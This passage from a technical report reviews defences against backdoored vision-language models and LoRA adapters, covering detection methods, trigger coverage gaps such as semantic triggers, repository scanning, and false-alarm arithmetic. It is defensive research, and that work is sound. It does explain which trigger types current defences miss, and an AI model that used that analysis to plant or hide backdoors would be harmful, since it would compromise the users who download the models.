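Real attention is less tidy than this, but an umbrella would still produce a much smaller drop in entropy than a patch. The more basic problem is that a clean model answering "What colour is the umbrella?" should attend to the same 58 tokens, so low entropy would not by itself indicate a backdoor. For mismatches, Zhong and colleagues report that their backdoored models focused more on the regions relevant to the question. A detector might be able to measure that extra focus, but it would not find attention on anything foreign to the scene.

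Against patches in LLaVA, BYE cut attack success from 97.3% to 0.05% on ScienceQA and to at most 1.4% on three other data sets. On InternVL2.5, attack success fell to between 7% and 12%. The tests covered different patch positions and patterns, and several patches in one image, but no other kind of trigger.

*TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, ICML 2026) repeated the test with a wider range of triggers and newer models. Its own method measures how attention divides among the system instructions, the image and the user's question. In a poisoned example, a few attention heads give far more or far less attention than usual to the system instructions. TCAP finds the heads in the later layers whose attention to the system instructions separates the examples into distinct groups, then combines their votes to decide which examples to remove.

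The table gives F1 scores on ScienceQA. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. A score of 100% means that the method flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones.

| Model | BYE, patch | BYE, blended image | TCAP, patch | TCAP, blended image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% | 98.3% |
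| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.7% | 2.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.1% | 15.9% | 96.4% | 95.0% |

One example in ten was poisoned, so flagging half of the data at random would give an F1 of 16.7%. BYE did no better than that on blended images, as the entropy argument predicts for a trigger that covers the whole picture. Its failure on patches in the two newer models is more surprising, because BYE was built to detect patches. Even patch triggers may cause attention collapse only in particular models, in which case it is not a general sign of a backdoor.

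TCAP did much better, with F1 scores between 82% and 100% across five visual triggers and three models. It also worked when the trigger was a greeting at the start of the question (100% on every model) or a particular sentence structure (88% to 100%). But a backdoor can survive filtering even when the F1 score is high. In the sentence-structure experiment, the InternVL2.5 model trained on the filtered data still gave the attacker's answer to 24% of triggered inputs.

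Five pixel changes and two text triggers are too few to support Liu and colleagues' claim that the attention pattern is universal. The pattern does not obviously depend on the trigger being small or foreign, so it might also appear when the trigger is an umbrella. It is harder to predict whether it would appear when the trigger is a mismatch between the image and the question, because the model has to use both together, and shifting attention away from either could make it miss the trigger.

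### Defences that change the training

Trainers who don't want to search for poisoned examples can try to stop the model from learning the backdoor. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, developed a method for models whose image encoder and main language layers stay frozen. They tested it on Otter, where training changes the word embeddings and the layers that connect image and text. The paper calls those layers adapters, though they are a built-in part of the model, unlike a LoRA file. The method adds two steps to training:

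- It makes small random changes to each example, such as shifting the colours, flipping the image, dropping words or substituting synonyms, and penalises the model if its internal features change as a result.
- It switches off the half of the connecting layers' channels that have been most active on average, because the researchers found unusually strong activity on poisoned examples.

The poisoning rate was 1%. These are the attack success rates on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs:

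| Trigger | Ordinary training | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern over the image | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Blended image | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| Hidden pixel changes (SSBA) | 84.8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised pixel changes (FTrojan) | 60.9% | 0.1% |
| Image and text together (TrojVQA) | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| VLTrojan | 97.2% | 3.4% |

Captions stayed as good as before or improved slightly, and training took 14% longer. Of all these defences, it best combines low attack success and low overhead with coverage of a broad range of pixel triggers.

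Xun and colleagues assume that a trigger is fixed and brittle, so that a shift in colour or position weakens it while the content of the image survives. A semantic trigger can survive too, because it is part of that content. An umbrella is still recognisable when flipped, and a question about a "hound" still disagrees with a picture of a cat. Penalising changes in the features could even help the model recognise an umbrella more reliably. A strong colour shift might break a trigger based on a colour mismatch, but it would also ruin legitimate questions about colour.

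Switching off the most active channels doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, so it may work better against semantic triggers. In a test on VLTrojan, this step alone reduced attack success from 81.9% to 8.0%. The random changes alone reduced it to 3.3%, and both together reduced it to 0.6%. But a common object used as a trigger may not cause unusually strong activity, because the model processed many like it in its original training.

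Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, start from what looks like the opposite assumption. They argue that a backdoored answer is abnormally stable. Their method makes a second copy of each training image and masks, scrambles or adds noise to a random block covering 1% to 5% of it. The training loss then has four parts:

total loss = task loss + λ₁ × patch loss + λ₂ × similarity + λ₃ × entropy penalty

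The patch loss keeps the model's internal features similar for the two copies, so that the model doesn't rely on any one small region. The similarity term penalises the model for giving nearly identical answer probabilities for both copies, as it would if it were producing an attacker's fixed phrase. The entropy penalty stops the model from becoming overconfident.

The assumptions that triggers are brittle and that the attacker's answer is stable can both be true of a patch. A flip or a colour shift changes the patch itself, while a small random block usually misses it. For semantic triggers, only the second assumption holds, because ordinary changes to the image break neither the umbrella nor the mismatch.

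That would favour the method of Fang and colleagues, except that it works much less well on the triggers they did test. With 5% poisoning on the OpenFlamingo model, it cut attack success from 98.9% to 48.7% for a patch, from 98.5% to 58.6% for a blended image and from 98.9% to 30.7% for a trigger that needs both image and text. It also lowered scores for clean captions by 7% to 10% and roughly doubled the computation needed for training. Older defences did worse. On Flickr30k, a patch worked 98.2% of the time without a defence, 88.5% with STRIP, 79.6% with entropy filtering and 53.0% with Fang's method.

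Fang and colleagues also tested their defence against InputAware, an attack whose pixel pattern changes with each image, much as umbrellas vary in appearance. Their discussion lists InputAware among the harder attacks to suppress, but in their results the defence suppressed it more than any other attack, from 98.1% to 27.1%. Varying the trigger is therefore not enough to defeat this defence, although InputAware's pattern is still foreign to the scene. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly alters local regions of the image and that more complex combinations of image and text need further tests.

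### Which triggers the tests covered

| Defence | Image triggers | Text or combined triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BYE | Single and multiple patches | None |
| Trap on Text | Patch, blended image | Patch plus an unrelated word |
| Xun and colleagues | Patch, blended image, wave pattern, two kinds of subtle pixel change | TrojVQA, VLTrojan |
| Fang and colleagues | Patch, blended image, low-frequency pattern, warping, pattern that varies with the image | One trigger that needs both |
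| TCAP | Patch, blended image, wave pattern, warping, frequency pattern | Greeting, sentence structure |

None of the five teams tested an object, an attribute such as colour, or a mismatch as a trigger. Sentence structure comes closest, because two questions can share it without sharing any words, but it concerns form rather than meaning. The combined triggers can't substitute for mismatches because they join a foreign pattern to a foreign word, so each half is already unusual. *BackdoorVLM* also found that models often learn mainly the text half of such triggers.

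The tests therefore show that nobody has good grounds for relying on these defences against semantic triggers, but they can't show that the defences miss such triggers. The case against the defences is strongest where a method's central step removes or ignores the trigger, as with Trap on Text and mismatches, and weakest for TCAP, whose signal has no clear connection to the trigger's appearance. Researchers have also published attacks that evade several of the older defences without using semantic triggers.

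### Whether the output gives the backdoor away

A defender might be able to look for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. However ordinary the trigger looks, the poisoned examples have to contain that answer and the model has to produce it.

This is largely right for the backdoors in these experiments. In the tests of BYE and TCAP, a tenth of the training examples had the answer "Backdoor Attack!". In ScienceQA, where the correct answers are single letters, that is about 620 of the 6,218 examples. The 250 mismatch examples of Zhong and colleagues all had the answer "bomb". A trainer who listed the most common answers would have found all of these in minutes, without knowing the trigger or running a model. Neither the BYE paper nor the TCAP paper compares its method with such a list.

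The odd answers also make it harder to tell what the attention-based methods detect. Both methods measure attention at the first token of the answer, where a poisoned example begins a fixed phrase and a clean one gives a letter. Some of the difference in attention could come from the kind of answer rather than the trigger. If so, TCAP might work on semantic triggers with strange outputs but fail on a patch that makes the model choose the wrong letter. An experiment where the trigger causes ordinary wrong answers would separate the two explanations.

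An attacker who wants an ordinary wrong answer leaves much less evidence. Lelle's filters answered "benign", which was also the correct answer for many clean messages. A model that calls a red light green, or picks option B instead of C, gives an answer that appears throughout any clean data set. The trainer can find the wrong answers only by checking each one against its image. Someone who only downloads the adapter can't make this check, and sees the attacker's answer only if the trigger appears.

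The reply is more promising if backdoors also leave a trace on ordinary inputs. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, report such a trace in how models spread their attention over clean images. Their method judges a whole model and needs neither the trigger nor the training data. It does need the official version of the same model and a small set of clean images with text. The steps are:

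1. Run both models on the clean examples and measure how widely each spreads its attention over the image in the first layer of the language model.
2. Express each measurement as a number of standard deviations from the official model's average.
3. Measure how far each result lies from the official model's median, in either direction.
4. Calculate the AUROC for telling the suspect model's distances from the official model's. If it is 0.8 or more, report a backdoor.

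The measure of spread is Tsallis entropy. If pⱼ is the share of the image attention that goes to token j, it is

(1 − Σ pⱼ^q) / (q − 1)

where q sets how much weight small shares get. With q = 2, for example, this is the probability that two tokens drawn at random according to these shares are different, so it is close to 1 for attention spread over the whole image and 0 for attention on a single token.

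The method averaged an F1 score of 98.5% and an AUROC of 0.966 on LLaVA and Otter against three attacks, Shadowcast, ImgTrojan and VL-Trojan. Each check took about four seconds on four graphics cards, so a platform could run one on every upload. Because the test images contain no trigger, it makes no difference whether the trigger is a patch or an object such as an umbrella.

The trigger could still matter indirectly, through the changes that training makes to the model. Ge and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor disturbs the way the model connects images with text. A common object might disturb this less than a foreign pattern, for the same reason that it might change an adapter's weights less. Ordinary fine-tuning also moves a model away from the official version. A harmless adapter for medical scans or satellite pictures could move it far enough to be flagged by a threshold that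 works for adapters trained on everyday photographs. The method also measures only the first layer, so a platform would need to check that an adapter changes that layer, or something earlier, before treating a normal score as a good sign.

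## What is known about backdoored adapters in public repositories

Nobody knows how many of the adapters on public platforms have backdoors. There are no known confirmed cases of someone publishing one to cause harm, but hardly anyone has looked. Hugging Face, the largest platform, scans uploads for malicious code, not for behaviour trained into the weights. Screening every adapter for such behaviour would be harder than laboratory results suggest, because even a small false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than real detections.

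### The number of adapters

Hugging Face (2026) reports more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, counts 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, an increase of more than 2,000 a day. These totals include adapters, full models and compressed copies. No exact count of adapters seems to exist, but *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) and Lelle both put the number of LoRAs on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands.

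Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 model descriptions that name exactly one PEFT method and found that 98.4% name LoRA. The failure of weight-based detectors on AdaLoRA would therefore affect few ordinary uploads, but a malicious publisher could choose AdaLoRA to evade detection.

About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for almost half of all downloads. Users often can't learn much from a model's description. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models and found that a third had no description at all. When a model and its parent both had descriptions, the parent's was about twice as long on average. About 30% of derived models had descriptions with wording typical of automatic generation.

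### Malicious code and malicious weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide code in a model file. This code may run as soon as someone loads the file and could steal data from the computer. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the model's weights, which does nothing to the computer itself.

Pickle, the usual file format for models made with the PyTorch library, can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. People usually share adapters in the newer safetensors format, which stores only numbers and short descriptions. This format protects users against hidden code but not against backdoors, which consist of ordinary numbers.

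Hugging Face's documentation lists five kinds of scan. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, the antivirus program ClamAV checks every file each time someone uploads a change. *Pickle Scanning* describes a tool that shows which outside functions a pickle file would load. Scanners from two security firms, JFrog and Protect AI, look for dangerous code in pickle and other formats, and the fifth scan looks for passwords and keys uploaded by accident. JFrog's scanner examines code inside the files, not what the model has learned to do, although *Third-party scanner* describes it as detecting malicious behaviour in models.

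*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls Hugging Face the only major platform with built-in scanners, so users elsewhere may have less protection. But the security firm Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face and no scanner detected it.

Hugging Face scans every file for viruses, contrary to the claim in Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) that nobody virus-scans safetensors files. But a virus scan of a safetensors adapter provides almost no information about whether it contains a backdoor.

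### Known cases

Attackers publish malicious model files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four pieces of real malware that its researchers found and reported to Hugging Face. All four were harmful code rather than behaviour trained into a model.

The adapter cases in the security literature are hypothetical or unconfirmed. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes two scenarios with a compromised LoRA adapter. It labels several other scenarios as actual attacks, but not these two. One of those labelled attacks, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration by researchers who altered the weights of a full model and uploaded it to Hugging Face. A Towards AI article presents a rogue LoRA adapter uploaded in 2024 as a real case, but no first-hand report seems to support it.

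Backdoored adapters made for research are a separate category from those made for attacks. If a scanner found copies of PADBench's backdoored adapters on a public platform, the backdoors would be real but would not be evidence of an attack. An adapter whose publisher openly advertises its harmful output is not a backdoor, because that behavior is not hidden.

The closest thing to a field measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute's work on detecting image-generation adapters that produce child sexual abuse material. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions and file metadata of 63,288 adapters from a large platform for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. The metadata for 13,224 of them included training details. Only 22 of these (0.2%) combined a rare trigger word with regularisation, which can preserve normal behaviour when the trigger is absent.

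Any of these 22 adapters may be harmless, because people who teach an image model to draw their dog often use the same combination, with a rare word standing for the dog. Publishers can also delete or falsify the records, and four-fifths of all the adapters examined had no detailed records. The figure therefore shows only that adapters with this pattern in their records are rare, and it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how common backdoors are.

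### Why the lack of cases proves little

A victim might never notice a backdoor. If a filter with a hidden trigger lets one attack through, the failure looks like any other mistake. Lelle notes that users often deploy adapters after a quick check at most, and if an adapter has only a few dozen users, none of them may ever examine it closely.

Suppose 100 public adapters have backdoors, and each has a 1% chance that someone discovers the backdoor and reports it. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of no reports at all is

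0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each of 100 backdoors has a 0.1% chance of being discovered, there is a 90% chance that none will be. Even with 100 backdoors, it is therefore quite likely that none would be discovered, unless the chance of discovering each one is well above 1%.

The lack of reports is some evidence that crude backdoors are not common in popular adapters. Users would probably have found a few by accident, particularly if the trigger was an everyday object or the output was as strange as "bomb". Attackers may also have had little reason to use backdoors while malicious code offered a more direct way into a user's computer. But a narrow backdoor in an obscure adapter could easily have gone unreported if its output looked like an ordinary error.

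### What official guidance recommends

OWASP warns that a malicious adapter can compromise a sound base model, that published models have no strong guarantees of origin, and that an attacker can tune a model to pass published safety benchmarks. Its recommendations include choosing trusted suppliers, keeping an inventory of components, checking signatures and file hashes, and testing models in the situations where they will be used.

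OWASP says that static inspection of models offers little assurance, and it describes tests for tampering and poisoning as emerging techniques. Its view of static inspection is reasonable for unknown attacks but too pessimistic for familiar ones, which weight-based detectors have caught almost without error in the laboratory.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI. According to an OECD summary, the attacks on generative AI include supply-chain attacks, the category to which a malicious adapter belongs. The NIST report lists defences for each category of attack and discusses their limitations. It gives companies a common vocabulary, but they can't use it to certify that an adapter is safe.

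Red Hat, a software company, advises users to vet, sign and evaluate adapters before deployment. A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would help against someone who replaces a clean adapter with a backdoored one, but a malicious publisher can also sign a backdoored adapter.

Hugging Face likewise suggests that users load pickle files from people and organisations they trust. Applying this advice to all models would exclude much of what people use, since independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025.

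### Scanners for trained-in backdoors

No institute or company appears to have published results from scanning a public repository for backdoors trained into models. The large published totals are for malicious code. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, for example, describes searches for it in PyTorch and pickle files.

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, comes closest to something a platform could use. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's output. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor:

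1. Prompt the model in a way that makes it reproduce fragments of its training data.
2. Pick out short passages that might contain the trigger.
3. Try the passages in prompts and rank them by how far they concentrate the model's attention on themselves and make its output predictable.

The ranking can succeed with only part of the trigger because, as Microsoft found, fragments and altered versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. Lelle's experiments suggest that this is true of only some triggers.

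Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some trained with LoRA and QLoRA. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. Microsoft planted the backdoors itself, so the test does not measure how common they are in public repositories. The scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that take images.

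A scanner can also be of little use for screening even if it never labels a clean model as backdoored. In a test reported in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the scanner correctly labelled all three backdoored models but marked all five clean ones "suspicious", so a platform would have had to investigate all eight.

### False alarms at the scale of a repository

Let p be the share of adapters with backdoors, R the detector's recall and F its false positive rate. The share of its alarms that are correct is

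pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

A detector with 97% recall and a 2% false positive rate would do slightly worse than the 100% accuracy that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reported in the laboratory. On a platform with 100,000 adapters, 100 of them backdoored, it would flag 97 backdoored adapters and 1,998 clean ones. Only 4.6% of its 2,095 alarms would be correct.

The table shows what happens at lower false positive rates. The last column gives the number of clean adapters a detector would have to check without a false alarm to establish, with 95% confidence, that its false positive rate is no higher than F. This is the smallest n for which (1 − F)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

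| False positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Clean test adapters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,998 | 4.6% | 149 |
| 1% | 999 | 8.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% | 29,956 |

The detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct, and about 0.01% for nine in ten to be correct. A test on 50 clean adapters is far too small to establish either rate. Even if the test produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be 5.8%, which would mean about 5,800 false alarms on this platform, with fewer than 2% of all alarms correct.

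The share of alarms that are correct depends as much on the assumed number of backdoored adapters as on the detector. At the original false positive rate of 2%, 33% of alarms would be correct if the platform had 1,000 backdoored adapters, but only 0.5% if it had 10. Nobody knows the real number, so a platform can't tell in advance how likely an alarm is to be correct.

### Clean adapters outside the laboratory

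The calculation also assumes that the clean test adapters resemble those on the platform. Khilar first measured a weight-based detector's false positive rate only on models trained in one way. In a later test with more varied training, the detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, but with only six clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

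*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked whether each adapter in a random sample of 80 public LoRAs matched its declared base model and made a noticeable change to it. 7.5% passed. Among those that loaded, 66% had a mismatch, such as an adapter trained on one version of a model and listed for another. An adapter on the wrong base model can behave oddly without a backdoor, so a behavioural detector might flag it.

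The researchers picked four adapters that had passed the checks, one each for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. The total size of an adapter's corrections ranged from 1.1 to 16.6. This much ordinary variation would hide the small increase in size that Lelle measured in poisoned adapters.

The adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed also differ from laboratory collections. Nearly half had a rank of 16, and at most about 5% had a rank of 256, the most common rank in PADBench. About a fifth of those whose structure was known changed no attention matrices, the only matrices that PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the spectral detector examine. These were image-generation adapters, so the proportions may differ for language and vision-language models.

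If backdoors are rare, a platform could estimate a detector's false positive rate on its own adapters without knowing which are clean. It would run the detector on a random sample and count every alarm as false. In the example with 100 backdoors, this would give a rate of about 2.1% instead of 2%. The method fails when the true false positive rate is nearly as low as the share of backdoored adapters, because many of the alarms are then real and someone has to investigate them.

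A second test could reduce false alarms. Running 1,260 test inputs on each of the 2,095 flagged adapters, as many as Lelle used per adapter, would take about 2.6 million short answers, compared with 126 million for the whole platform. If this test caught 90% of the backdoored adapters among them and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, about 87 backdoored and 40 clean adapters would still be flagged, so 69% of the final alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but an adapter listed for the wrong base model might be wrongly flagged by both. The 90% is also optimistic when nobody knows the trigger. For a vision-language adapter, the test inputs would have to include the object, or the mismatch between image and question, that triggers the backdoor.
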